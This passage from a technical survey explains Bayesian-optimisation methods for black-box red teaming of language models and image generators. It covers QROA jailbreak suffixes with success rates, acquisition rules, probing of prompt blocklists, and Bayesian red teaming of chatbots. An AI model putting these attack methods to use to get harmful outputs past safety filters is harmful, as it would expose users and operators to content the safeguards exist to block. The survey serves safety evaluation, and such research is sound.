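where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. They compare a slope of $-2$ with deviation 1 and a slope of $-0.2$ with deviation 0.1. Both directions have a 97.7% chance of leading downhill, so the earlier rule cannot separate them, but the expected drops are about 2.05 and 0.21.

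Suwandi and Yin tested GRAPE by attacking two image classifiers. It needed an average of 216 queries for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 341 for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The closest competing method needed 719 and 1,123, or 3.3 times as many. The 5.4-fold speedup reported in the abstract is an average over all the competing methods, including random search. Most of the gain came from the rule for choosing directions, since the digits still needed only 371 queries when random queries replaced the refinement stage.

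These counts don't apply to a guarded generator. The attacker in the experiments saw the classifier's scores for every label and tried to minimise the gap between the score of the right label and that of the best wrong one. That gap narrows smoothly as an attack gets closer, while a generator that blocks a prompt returns no such score. At least one figure in the preprint also cannot be right as described. The preprint reports that random search on digits averaged 1,971 queries with a standard deviation of 498, but each run stopped at 2,000, and ten runs with that limit and that average cannot have a standard deviation above about 92.

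The paper's other test is closer to prompt attacks, though it has nothing to do with safety. The task is to find the best of the 5,014 prompts in BoLT, which Chew and colleagues scored by how accurately a language model solved mathematics problems with each one. The prompts are represented as embeddings with 128 to 768 coordinates. GRAPE takes a continuous step in this space and then moves to the nearest prompt in the pool. Standard global methods stalled between $-2$ and $-4$ on the logarithm of the gap to the best prompt, or 2 to 14 percentage points short if these are natural logarithms. Suwandi and Yin note that Chew and colleagues also found standard Bayesian optimisation almost indistinguishable from random search on such embeddings. GRAPE finished below $-10$ at every embedding size.

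That result is hard to interpret. The benchmark has 500 problems, so if each score is a simple share of them, the smallest possible gap above zero is 0.002, and its natural logarithm is about $-6.2$. An average below $-10$ would then mean that many runs found the best prompt exactly and that the program replaced the logarithm of zero with a large negative number. The paper is also unclear about the query budget. It sets 200 outer iterations for this task, of up to 35 queries each, which would be enough to test the entire pool, but elsewhere it describes the results as gaps after a given number of evaluations. GRAPE may well be much better than its rivals at finding good prompts, but the test does not establish how few queries it needs.

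### A neural network as the surrogate

Fitting a Gaussian process exactly to $n$ queries requires inverting an $n \times n$ matrix, which takes time proportional to $n^3$, so doubling the number of queries makes each fit take eight times as long. Zhang and colleagues make at most 49 queries per target, so their fitting time is negligible. With 30,000 queries, the matrix has 900 million entries, and a single exact fit takes on the order of $10^{13}$ operations.

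*Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (Jawad, Chenik and Brunel, 2024) uses a neural network instead, with budgets of that size. QROA searches for a suffix, a string of tokens that makes a language model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The attacker sees only the model's finished text.

The paper treats the search as a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces many machines with unknown average payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines that are still unfamiliar. In QROA each possible suffix $x$ is a machine, and the payout is a classifier's rating, between 0 and 1, of how harmful the model's response $t$ to the request $I$ is. The search tries to maximise the average payout:

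$$S(x, I) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\,f(I,t)\,].$$

An ordinary bandit method learns about each option separately, which is impossible here because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens gives $10^{40}$ suffixes of length ten. The neural network shares information between suffixes. Its first layer is an embedding taken from an existing language model, so a score for one suffix also changes the predictions for similar ones. The search retrains the network as results come in and adds a bonus to suffixes whose scores are still uncertain.

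Jawad and colleagues tested the attack on 50 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if its best suffix worked in at least 20% of repeated trials.

| Target model | Requests broken with 5,000 queries | Requests broken with 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 92% |
| Vicuna 7B | 50% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% | 44% |
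| Llama 2 7B | 16% | 24% |

The abstract reports success rates above 80%, but only three of these six models exceeded that. The definition of success is also generous, because it counts a suffix that works one time in five. All six models are now old, so the table doesn't show how well the method works on current systems.

A suffix found in one search can be reused on other requests. When Jawad and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 20 requests at once, it also worked on 92% of 50 unseen requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 25% of those to Llama 2, by the same 20% standard. Each unseen request then needed only one query per trial, but the queries used in the original search still count towards the total.

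Later work changed the set of candidate prompts at least as much as it changed the surrogate. QROA searches a vast number of token strings, most of them gibberish. Zhang and colleagues instead have a language model write 49 fluent prompts and use a Gaussian process to choose among them, which cuts the number of queries from thousands to dozens. The systems under attack are too different to say how much of the saving comes from the surrogate. Outside security, Chew and colleagues compared a wide range of optimisation methods on language-model tasks and found that Bayesian methods generally did better, but no single method was best on every task.

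### When the scores mislead the surrogate

A surrogate can only be as good as the scores it receives, and a guarded generator supplies uninformative ones. In the attack score of Zhang and colleagues, every blocked query scores exactly 0, so a prompt that a filter only just caught scores the same as one that had no chance of passing. Suppose the umbrella tester's first five prompts are all blocked. With a prior mean of 0, the posterior mean is then 0 for every untested prompt, so the surrogate cannot rank them by expected score and can only distinguish tested prompts from untested ones. Fitting the surrogate also becomes a problem. Without noise, the signal deviation that makes five zeros most probable is zero, which amounts to predicting that no prompt will ever work, so in practice the software has to impose a minimum.

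Blocks also create abrupt jumps in a function that the kernel treats as smooth. A blocklist matches exact words, so "a walker under an umbrella" might score 0 while "a walker under a parasol" scores 0.20, although their embeddings are close together. In this case, the short length scale was more than 500 times as probable. The surrogate can end up treating all neighbours as unrelated or, if it has a noise term, treating the jump as chance. Both outcomes lose useful information, since the tester would like to keep the smooth part (which scenes look like umbrellas) and learn the jump separately.

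The same difficulty arises in BoLT, where one task is to find the fastest way of spreading a training run over many processors, and some settings run out of memory before anyone can measure their speed. Chew and colleagues record memory use separately and fill in the missing speed with that of the nearest setting that worked, rather than treating a failure as a speed of zero. An attacker could likewise record blocked attempts separately from image scores. However, memory readings show how close each successful run came to the limit, while a filter that lets an attempt through gives no such measure. Only the safety scores that some providers offer developers come close to providing this information.

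The surrogate's predictions can also be wrong because scores vary by chance. The formulas above assume that this noise has the same size for every prompt, but it varies. The score of a prompt that is always blocked has no noise, while the score of one that is blocked half the time jumps between 0 and a high value. For another BoLT task, Chew and colleagues estimated how the noise varied by repeating 100 measurements five times each. An attacker limited to 49 queries cannot do anything similar. The likelihood given by Zhang and colleagues has no separate noise term. Unless their kernel includes one, the surrogate treats each score as exact and can overrate a prompt that produced a high-scoring picture by chance.

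QROA does not repeat queries during the search and relies on its network to smooth out random variation in the results. But at the end, Jawad and colleagues test each promising suffix 30 more times and keep only those that pass a statistical test. Confirming one suffix takes more than half the queries that Zhang and colleagues allow for an entire search.

An evaluator can check a surrogate by comparing its predicted ranking of held-out candidates with their true ranking. Chew and colleagues did this for the models that stand in for real training runs in BoLT. Their predictor of how well a language model would follow instructions had only six inputs and was trained on 5,931 runs, and its rank correlation with the true results was 0.76. A surrogate fitted to five prompts is unlikely to rank candidates that well, and its accuracy is hard to measure with so few scores. It is more practical to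 test whether the search finds a success sooner than random choice from the same pool.

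## Acquisition functions: choosing the next query

For every untested prompt, the surrogate gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a variance $v(x)$. An acquisition function combines them into a single number, and the search sends the prompt with the largest value. The calculation uses no queries, so the search can repeat it for the whole pool before each query.

The searcher can exploit, by trying the prompt with the highest predicted score, or explore, by trying the prompt whose score is least certain, meaning it has the largest variance. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains that neither works well alone. A search that only exploits tends to get stuck in the first fairly good region it finds. Exploring alone uses queries on prompts that probably score badly, and it ignores the responses, because they do not change the variances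 while the kernel stays fixed.

### Four rules

Let $\tau(x) = \sqrt{v(x)}$ be the standard deviation of the prediction and $y^+$ the best score so far. As before, $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal.

Expected improvement is the most common rule. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, derives it from a thought experiment. One query remains, and afterwards the searcher will keep the best prompt tested. If the new score beats $y^+$, the searcher gains the difference, and otherwise gains nothing. Averaging this gain over the surrogate's prediction gives

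$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-y^+,\,0)\big] = \big(\mu(x)-y^+\big)\,\Phi(z) + \tau(x)\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu(x)-y^+}{\tau(x)}.$$

The acquisition function increases with both a prompt's predicted score and the uncertainty of that prediction. A prompt with an uncertain prediction can therefore rank first even if its predicted score is below the best score so far.

Probability of improvement is the chance that the score exceeds some bar $b$:

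$$\mathrm{PI}(x) = P\big(f(x) > b\big) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-b}{\tau(x)}\right).$$

The threshold is usually $y^+$, but it can also be the score at which the searcher would declare success. This rule doesn't account for the size of the gain, so it ranks a near-certain tiny improvement above a likely large one.

The upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of the score:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x) = \mu(x) + \kappa\,\tau(x).$$

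The weight $\kappa$ sets how strongly the search favours exploration over exploitation. With $\kappa = 0$ it only exploits, and with a very large $\kappa$ it only explores.

Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson, uses chance instead of a formula for the value of a query. The program draws one random function $\tilde f$ from the surrogate's posterior distribution and sends the prompt that would be best if that function were the true one:

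$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \tilde f(x), \qquad \tilde f \sim p(f \mid \text{scores so far}).$$

Each prompt therefore has the same chance of selection as the surrogate gives it of being the best in the pool.

### Two candidates

Suppose the best score so far is 0.20 and a score above 0.26 counts as success. Candidate A has a predicted score of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Candidate B has a predicted score of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.06.

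For A, $z = 2$ and the expected improvement is $0.02 \times 0.977 + 0.01 \times 0.054 \approx 0.0201$. For B, $z \approx -0.17$ and it is $-0.01 \times 0.434 + 0.06 \times 0.393 \approx 0.0193$. (The closed form printed in Frazier's tutorial goes wrong when the prediction exceeds the best score. It would give about 0.001 for A and reverse the choice.)

| Rule | A | B | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|
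| Expected improvement over 0.20 | 0.0201 | 0.0193 | A |
| Probability of improvement over 0.20 | 97.7% | 43.4% | A |
| Upper confidence bound, $\kappa = 2$ | 0.24 | 0.31 | B |
| Thompson sampling, if the two scores are independent | 69% | 31% | A, more often |
| Probability of passing 0.26 | 0.003% | 12% | B |

Expected improvement selects A, which will almost certainly raise the best score to about 0.22. That is nearly worthless to a searcher who needs a success, because 0.22 is still a failure. B will probably score below the current best, but it has a 12% chance of passing the threshold.

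The problem is the reference point. If we measure improvement from 0.26 instead of 0.20, the expected improvement is about 0.0036 for B and less than $10^{-7}$ for A. The upper confidence bound doesn't use the threshold, and it picks B here only because $\kappa$ is above 0.6, the value at which the two candidates tie.

The last row gives the chance that a prompt's average score passes 0.26, but an attacker may need only one picture to pass. Suppose the scores of single pictures vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.05. The next picture then has about a 22% chance of passing for A and 18% for B, so A is the better choice. If the standard deviation is below about 0.04, B is better. A red team should use the probability for the average if it wants a prompt that works reliably, and include the variation between pictures if it wants to know whether a forbidden picture can ever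 appear.

Noise also makes it worthwhile to repeat a query. Ten tries of A would produce at least one passing picture about 90% of the time. The standard version of expected improvement would never select A again, because it assumes exact scores and so equals zero for every prompt already tested. Frazier notes that "the best score so far" also has no clear meaning when scores are noisy. A lucky picture sets $y^+$ too high, and the rule then undervalues good candidates. A common fix is to replace $y^+$ with the highest posterior mean among the tested prompts.

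### Matching the rule to the goal

When the goal is to find the highest score, the choice between the standard rules often makes little difference. Srinivas and colleagues compared several on temperature readings from 46 sensors, a pool about as small as the 49 prompts that Zhang and colleagues use for each target. Expected improvement and the upper confidence bound clearly beat the other rules, with no significant difference between the two. On traffic data and artificial functions, probability of improvement did equally well. These searches started with a good kernel, which the researchers estimated from two-thirds of the recorded data. An attacker facing an unfamiliar target has no such data from which to estimate a kernel.

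A searcher who needs any one success has a different problem, which statisticians study as active search. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, start with a finite pool in which some items are targets and a query reveals whether an item is one of them. The value of a search is the number of targets it finds:

$$u = \sum_i y_i, \qquad y_i \in \{0, 1\}.$$

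With one query left, the expected value is the number of targets already found plus the probability that the next item is a target. The best last query is therefore the item most likely to be a target, however little the searcher would learn from it. In the example, with exact scores, that item is B.

A searcher who wants many successes can count them over the whole budget, but this count rewards near copies. If one prompt works, small variations of it probably work too, and fifty such successes reveal only one weakness. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore modifies expected improvement by subtracting a penalty for similarity to prompts that have already succeeded.

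Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, take another approach to finding failures in generative models. With a failure threshold $\lambda$, their rule is

$$\alpha(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[\mu(x) + \beta\,\tau(x) \ge \lambda\big]\; v(x).$$

The first factor removes prompts that are unlikely to be failures, and the second picks the least certain of the rest. We can add to the example a candidate C with a predicted score of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.02, so its score is almost certain to exceed 0.26. With $\beta = 2$, the rule excludes A and picks B over C, because B's variance is nine times C's. With $\beta = 0$, only C remains.

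Huang and colleagues tested the rule by looking for questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answers wrongly, so the failures are reasoning errors and no defence is involved. On a set of general-knowledge questions, Gemini failed 48.0% of the questions the rule selected and 17.3% of randomly chosen ones, and the rule found the first failure after 3.0 queries instead of 9.3. On school mathematics, the failure rates were 30.0% and 7.0%. However, the rule's failures were less varied, scoring about 0.7 for diversity of meaning on both sets, on a scale where random selection scored 1.00. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the acquisition function, because the surrogate had learned from earlier test results that random selection did not use.

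### Mapping the boundary

An operator may want to find a filter's boundary more than to collect failures. Statisticians call finding the boundary level-set estimation. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) defines the task as classifying every input as above or below a threshold $h$ with as few queries as possible.

The obvious rule is to query the input whose side of the threshold is least certain. It can get stuck, though. If an input's true score is almost exactly $h$, the surrogate will still be unsure which side it is on after measuring it precisely, so the search keeps returning to it. The straddle rule from the mid-2000s reduces this problem by rewarding uncertainty about the score itself. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) gives it as

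$$\alpha(x) = -\,|\mu(x) - h| + \beta\,\tau(x).$$

It resembles the upper confidence bound, except that a score far above the threshold counts against a candidate as much as one far below. With $h = 0.26$ and $\beta = 2$, the values are $-0.02$ for A, $0.05$ for B and $-0.04$ for C. C, the almost certain success, comes last because the searcher would learn nothing new about the boundary by querying it. A red team that used this rule to look for failures would therefore skip the easiest ones.

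The weight $\beta$ must be chosen here too. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) proposes drawing $\beta^2$ from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom at every step. The weight then averages about 1.25 and does not grow with the number of queries or the size of the pool.

Maximising a score and mapping a boundary are mathematically similar problems. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm, TruVAR, that handles both in one framework. TruVAR also allows queries to differ in cost and noise, which would suit a generator whose scores vary more for some prompts than for others.

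### Looking only one step ahead

Expected improvement is myopic, meaning that it scores each query as if it were the last. Myopic rules can rank a query too low when it is unlikely to succeed but would improve later choices.

Garnett and colleagues give a small example, to which we can add numbers. Two queries remain. Prompts P and Q behave alike, so there is a 25% chance that both succeed and a 75% chance that both fail. Prompt R is unrelated to them and has a 30% chance of success. A one-step rule tries R first and then P, and finds $0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55$ successes on average. A searcher who looks two steps ahead tries P first. If it succeeds, Q will too, and if it fails, R is still available:

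$$0.25 \times 2 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.725.$$

If the searcher needs only one success, the order of P and R makes no difference in this example. The search tries the second only if the first fails, and the chance of at least one success is 47.5% either way. A myopic search for one success can still do worse when it skips a query that is unlikely to work but would reveal which other prompts are promising.

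The loss from planning less far ahead has no general limit. Garnett and colleagues prove that for any two planning lengths and any factor, there is a problem in which the longer plan finds at least that many times as many targets as the shorter one. Their proof uses large groups of linked items, each with a low chance of being a target. A search with a short plan skips these groups for smaller ones that are more likely to yield a target soon.

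Planning $\ell$ steps over a pool of $n$ items takes computing time proportional to $(2n)^\ell$. With 49 prompts, $(2n)^\ell$ is about 9,600 for two steps and 940,000 for three. Garnett and colleagues shorten the calculation for some surrogates by discarding items that cannot be the best choice.

In practice the loss may be small. Frazier describes research on a threshold-classification problem for which the best plan can be computed. A one-step rule called the knowledge gradient, which picks the query expected to raise the highest posterior mean the most, came within 98% of the best plan. This suggests that the theorem describes a worst case rather than a typical one, but such problems have convenient structure, so the result does not settle how much planning would help against a guarded generator.

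### Batches

A searcher who can send several queries at once may prefer to choose them all before seeing any responses. Taking the top few candidates from the usual ranking works badly because they may be near copies of each other. For example, B alone has a 12% chance of passing 0.26. If the searcher adds a prompt that always gets the same score as B, the chance that at least one passes is still 12%. Adding a prompt with an independent 12% chance raises it to 23%.

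Frazier gives a version of expected improvement that values a batch of $q$ prompts by the best score among them:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x_1,\dots,x_q) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(\max_{i} f(x_i) - y^+,\; 0\big)\Big].$$

Finding the best batch is hard because there are so many possible batches. A shortcut called the Constant Liar builds the batch one prompt at a time. After each choice, the program assumes a score for that prompt, usually its predicted score, refits the surrogate and chooses again. Refitting lowers the uncertainty around prompts already in the batch, so the program is less likely to choose near copies of them.

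Rules based only on variance do not need made-up scores, because a program can calculate the new variances before any response arrives. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes batch methods that rely on this. Lee and colleagues choose their batches with a determinantal point process, a random selection method that favours sets whose members differ.

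Sending prompts in batches saves time but does not reduce the number of queries. The response to one prompt cannot inform the choice of others in the same batch, and a searcher who needs only one success uses the whole batch of queries even if the first prompt works.

### When to stop

A searcher who wants the highest score or the most failures has reason to use the whole budget. One who needs only one success can stop at the first, which is called early stopping. If every query had an independent 12% chance of success, a search with early stopping and a budget of 49 queries would send about eight on average.

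The search stops when the attack score passes a threshold, but that score may not match the judge's verdict. If the threshold is too low, the search ends on a picture that the judge rejects, with most of the query budget unused. If it is too high, the search continues past a picture that the judge would have accepted. Stopping at the first score above the threshold also favours pictures that scored high by chance, so the winning prompt will tend to score lower on later runs.

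A searcher can also stop when the remaining candidates look too poor. One simple rule is to continue while the probability of success multiplied by the value of a success exceeds the cost of a query. With a 12% chance, the next query is worthwhile if a success is worth more than the cost of about eight queries. This rule is myopic too, because it leaves out the information gained from a failed query. It also relies on the surrogate's probabilities, which are based on almost no evidence after five blocked prompts. Stopping this way therefore doesn't show that the pool contains no successful prompt.

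### What regret guarantees assume

Some acquisition rules come with mathematical guarantees. Srinivas and colleagues prove theirs for the upper confidence bound. The regret of query $t$ is the difference between the best possible score and the true score of the prompt sent, and the cumulative regret adds these up:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f(x^*) - f(x_t)\big].$$

A search is called no-regret if its average regret $R_T/T$ falls to zero as $T$ grows. The best prompt tried scores at least as high as the average, so the best score found by such a search also approaches the maximum possible.

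For a finite pool of $N$ prompts, the proof sets the weight to

$$\kappa_t = \sqrt{2\log\!\left(\frac{N t^2 \pi^2}{6\delta}\right)}$$

and shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_T \le \sqrt{C\,T\,\kappa_T^2\,\gamma_T}.$$

Here $C$ depends on the noise, and $\gamma_T$ is the most information that $T$ queries could give about $f$. If scores are closely correlated, a few queries give most of the information about $f$, so $\gamma_T$ grows slowly and the average regret falls.

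This bound is not very informative for a short search. It is tightest when all the scores are perfectly correlated, in which case every prompt has the same score and the true shortfall is zero. Even then, with the earlier values of 0.1 for the signal deviation and 0.05 for the noise, and with 49 prompts, 49 queries and $\delta = 0.1$, it guarantees only that the average shortfall is at most about 0.28, which is larger than the success threshold of 0.26. The required weight $\kappa$ is also high, at 3.7 for the first query and 4.8 for the tenth. Srinivas and colleagues got better results in their experiments after dividing $\kappa^2$ by five.

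Cumulative regret is also an odd measure for an attacker who needs only one success, because it penalises every low-scoring query, and the attacker may not care how badly failed attempts scored.

The guarantee for a finite pool assumes that the true scores are a random draw from the surrogate's prior, with the right kernel and normal noise of known variance. An attacker who fits the kernel to five scores cannot know that it is right. The type of kernel may also be wrong, because a smooth kernel assigns extremely low probability to the abrupt jumps that filters create. Frazier's similar conditions for Bayesian optimisation in general include a continuous function, usually no more than 20 input dimensions, and independent noise of constant variance, all of which a guarded generator can violate.

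Srinivas and colleagues also prove a version for functions that are not random draws from the prior. It requires only a limit on the function's roughness, as measured by the kernel, and bounded noise that averages zero regardless of what came before. A function that jumps between neighbouring prompts is rougher but can still qualify. This version needs a much larger weight, however. With the same noise and $\delta$ as above, $\kappa$ would have to exceed 230 by the tenth query, so the search would explore with almost no regard for the predicted scores.

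Both versions assume that $f$ stays the same throughout the search. An operator can update a filter at any time, and some defences react to the queries themselves, as Blacklight does when it detects an attack in progress. If a prompt scored 0.20 before an update but would now be blocked, the surrogate still predicts about 0.20 for it and its neighbours, with little uncertainty, so the search is unlikely to test them again. A tester could add the time of each query as another input to the kernel, so that old scores count for less, but the search would then lose information over time and need more queries to replace it.

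## Searching for many different failures: Bayesian red teaming

A search that stops at its first success gives an operator one weakness to fix. Lee and colleagues designed Bayesian red teaming to find as many different failures as a query budget allows. It was an early application of Bayesian optimisation to generative models. Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot, and they counted an offensive exchange as a failure.

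The judge was the BAD classifier, named after the Bot Adversarial Dialogue dataset. It reads the user's message $u$ together with the chatbot's reply and gives the pair a score $f(u)$ between $-1$ and 1. Any score above 0 counts as a failure. If $T$ is the set of messages sent, $T^+$ the failures among them and $N$ the query budget, the aim is to

$$\text{maximise } |T^+| \quad\text{subject to}\quad |T| = N, \quad \text{Self-BLEU}(T^+) \le D.$$

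Self-BLEU measures how many words and word pairs each message shares with the others in a set, on a scale from 0 to 100. A lower value means more variety. Messages in larger sets overlap more by chance, so Lee and colleagues compared sets of different sizes by averaging the measure over random subsets of 100 failures.

The search chooses from a fixed pool of messages. Some pools came from published dialogues, and others from language models that wrote questions to ask someone. For the chatbots, the pools held 63,000 to one million messages. A Gaussian process over sentence embeddings predicts $f$ for the messages the search has not yet sent.

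### The penalty and the cap

To handle the limit on overlap, the search subtracts a penalty from the score:

$$L(u) = f(u) - \lambda\, g(u),$$

where $g(u)$ is the overlap of the failures found so far once $u$ joins them. A program can compute $g$ without querying the target, so the penalty lowers the predicted value of a message but leaves its variance unchanged.

If expected improvement measured gains from the best value so far, as it usually does, one very offensive reply would set a bar that milder failures of other kinds could not clear. Lee and colleagues cap the scores in the reference at the failure threshold:

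$$L^+ = \max_i \big[\min(f(t_i),\, 0) - \lambda\, g(t_i)\big],$$

where $t_i$ is the $i$-th message sent.

Suppose overlap runs from 0 to 1, $\lambda = 0.3$, and the search has found one failure, with a score of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.6. Without the cap, the reference is $0.9 - 0.18 = 0.72$. A new kind of message with a predicted score of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.3 has a value of 0.11, so its expected improvement is almost zero if the prediction is fairly certain. With the cap, the reference falls to $-0.18$, and the same message gives an improvement of 0.29.

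However, the cap applies only to past scores. A near copy of the first failure, with a predicted score of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8, has a value of 0.66 and still ranks above the new kind of message. The new kind ranks higher only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.4. The cap therefore stops the bar from rising, but the penalty has to keep near copies from outranking new kinds of message.

After each batch, the program raises $\lambda$ by 1% if the failures overlap too much, and lowers it by about 1% if their overlap is more than one point below the limit $D$. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues set $D$ 0.1 points below the Self-BLEU of a competing method. The small advantages in variety that they report for the standard version, such as 50.8 against 51.6 for random choice, mostly show that the search met this limit, and don't show how varied its failures could have been.

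### Editing messages and choosing batches

The standard version can send only messages from the pool. The edit-based version can first replace up to three words in a message. A language model that fills in blanks proposes up to 40 replacements for each word, so a 20-word message can have about 73 million versions with exactly three changes. Scoring a version uses no queries, but there are too many to score them all.

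Lee and colleagues use two Gaussian processes. The selector predicts the best score that editing a given message could achieve, and the program uses this prediction to choose a starting message. The editor predicts the score of a particular edited version. The program compares all single replacements, keeps the one with the highest expected improvement and repeats this twice more, which takes at most 2,400 predictions. After the query, the program adds the new score to both models' training data. The selector's data is imperfect because the edit the program tried may not have been the best one available.

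Each search starts with 50 random messages and then sends batches of ten. To build a batch, the program takes the 200 messages with the highest expected improvement and picks the best one. It then adds nine more from the 200, one at a time, choosing each to keep the determinant of the batch's covariance matrix as large as possible. For two messages with equal variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the determinant is $v^2(1-\rho^2)$, which is close to zero when the messages are near copies.

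To keep the fitting fast, the program uses at most 1,000 past queries, chosen to be far apart in the embedding space. An exact fit to 1,000 queries takes 1/8,000 of the computation needed to fit all 20,000. On one of the dialogue pools, a full search on a single graphics processor took 3 hours with the standard version and 13 hours with the edit-based one.

### How much the search gained over a cheap score

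A tester can also rank the pool without a surrogate. The same classifier scores each user message on its own, before the chatbot replies, and the tester sends the 20,000 messages it rates most offensive. Lee and colleagues tested this ranking alone and as an extra input to the surrogate. The table gives the percentage of 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B that the classifier counted as failures.

| Pool | Random choice | Cheap score alone | Surrogate alone | Surrogate with cheap score | Surrogate with edits |
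|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (written by a language model) | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 39.1 |
| OPT-66B (written by a language model) | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 52.5 | 70.8 |
| ConvAI2 (dialogues) | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
| BAD (dialogues meant to provoke chatbots) | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |

The comparison most favourable to the surrogate was on the Bloom pool, where random choice found about 160 failures, the standard version 2,060 and the edit-based version 7,820. On the BAD pool, an easily computed score alone reached 57.2%, and adding the surrogate raised that only to 57.5%. Without that score, the surrogate did worse than simply ranking by the score on three of the five pools. It was far behind on the OPT-66B pool, but combining the two reached 52.5% there, 11 points more than the ranking alone. The surrogate's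 value therefore depends on how well the easily computed score already identifies failures.

Scoring messages by their own toxicity may succeed partly because the judge reads the message and the reply together, so an offensive message can raise the score of a harmless reply. A separate experiment used GPT-3 continuations stored in an existing dataset, with no live queries. Its judge, the toxicity-rating service Perspective API, saw only the continuation. Ranking inputs by toxicity then found failures in 24.0% of cases, compared with 34.1% for random choice. But giving the same score to the surrogate as an extra input raised the share of failures found from 50.6% to 59.1%. The surrogate can learn from the results whether more toxic inputs work better, which a ranking simply assumes.

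Much of the improvement in the last column comes from widening the pool. About 1,280 of the 116,000 ConvAI2 messages (1.1%) produce a failure, so even a perfect search of that pool could not exceed 6.4% with 20,000 queries. The surrogate with the easily computed score had already found about three-quarters of those failures. The edit-based version reached 44.0% because it could use messages outside the pool. Lee and colleagues did not include random edits among their baselines, so the results don't show how much of this gain came from choosing the edits well.

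Failures are harder to find when the message looks harmless, and a prompt filter is also most likely to miss them. When Lee and colleagues removed every message that the classifier considered offensive, the success rate of the edit-based search with the easily computed score fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on the Bloom pool, compared with 0.6% for random choice.

A surrogate also needs failures that form a pattern. In *AutoODD*, which cites Bayesian red teaming, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) combine Gaussian processes with a language-model agent that proposes tests. They trained a small classifier on coloured digits, leaving out some of the 100 combinations of digit and colour, and measured how quickly the agent found the gaps. The agent did much better when a whole digit or colour was missing than when ten random combinations were. In a second test, on software that detects nearby aircraft,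 the agent searched 1,440 combinations of weather, season, time of day and scenery. Martin and colleagues found that the Gaussian processes helped more there than in the smaller digit problem. Both experiments were small, and neither target had a defence.

### Other targets

Lee and colleagues found the same general pattern on two other open chatbots, GODEL-large and DialoGPT-large. They also sent 5,000 messages from the BAD pool to each of two chatbots based on GPT-3.5. For Friend chat, the failure rate was 10.7% with random choice, 40.8% with the ranking and 64.2% with the edit-based search. For Marv, which has a sarcastic persona, the rate was 85.4% with the ranking and 82.8% with the edit-based search.

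The only image generator tested was Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a pool of 79,000 prompts and a budget of 5,000 queries. A failure was a picture that the model's own safety filter flagged. Random choice produced failures 5.5% of the time, the standard search 27.6% and the edit-based search 71.3%. In a product with the filter switched on, the user would see none of these pictures, so the experiment shows how to make the generator produce unsafe pictures efficiently, but not how to get them past an output filter.

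In all these experiments, the search received a graded score for every query, never just a notice that the query had been blocked. The targets also date from 2023 or earlier, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current products with several layers of defence.

### Did the search find real and different failures?

To check whether the search had exploited the classifier's mistakes, Lee and colleagues asked three human raters to vote on each of 500 exchanges per method from the ConvAI2 pool. For the edit-based search, the classifier flagged 224 exchanges as failures, and the raters confirmed 131 of them, or 58.5%. The confirmation rates for two competing methods, which used a language model to write new messages, were 38.2% and 28.1%. Lee and colleagues concluded that the search had not overfitted the classifier severely.

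The same counts also suggest that the edit-based search drifted towards messages that fool the classifier. In its sample, the classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the exchanges that raters considered inoffensive, compared with 8% and 14% for the other methods. Even so, the edit-based search found almost four times as many real failures, with raters judging 186 exchanges in its sample offensive, compared with 48 in each of the others. Confirmation rates tend to rise when real failures are common, so they can obscure the classifier's errors on inoffensive exchanges.

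Word overlap is also a weak measure of difference. The umbrella tester might get pictures by asking for a parasol in one sentence and a brolly in another, with no words shared between them. Self-BLEU would treat these prompts as varied, but both work because the blocklist is missing a synonym. *DiveR-CT* (2024) adds measures based on the distance between sentence embeddings, which can recognise paraphrases. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) objects that distance between embeddings does not guarantee varied attack styles or kinds of harm either.

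*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) makes the categories explicit. Its program keeps a grid in which each cell stands for a kind of prompt, such as one combination of harm and attack style. It repeatedly alters a prompt from the grid and stores the result if it is the best so far for its cell. This approach doesn't need a penalty because a strong attack of one kind can't displace a weaker one of another kind. But someone must choose the categories in advance, and the search can't report a kind of failure that has no cell.

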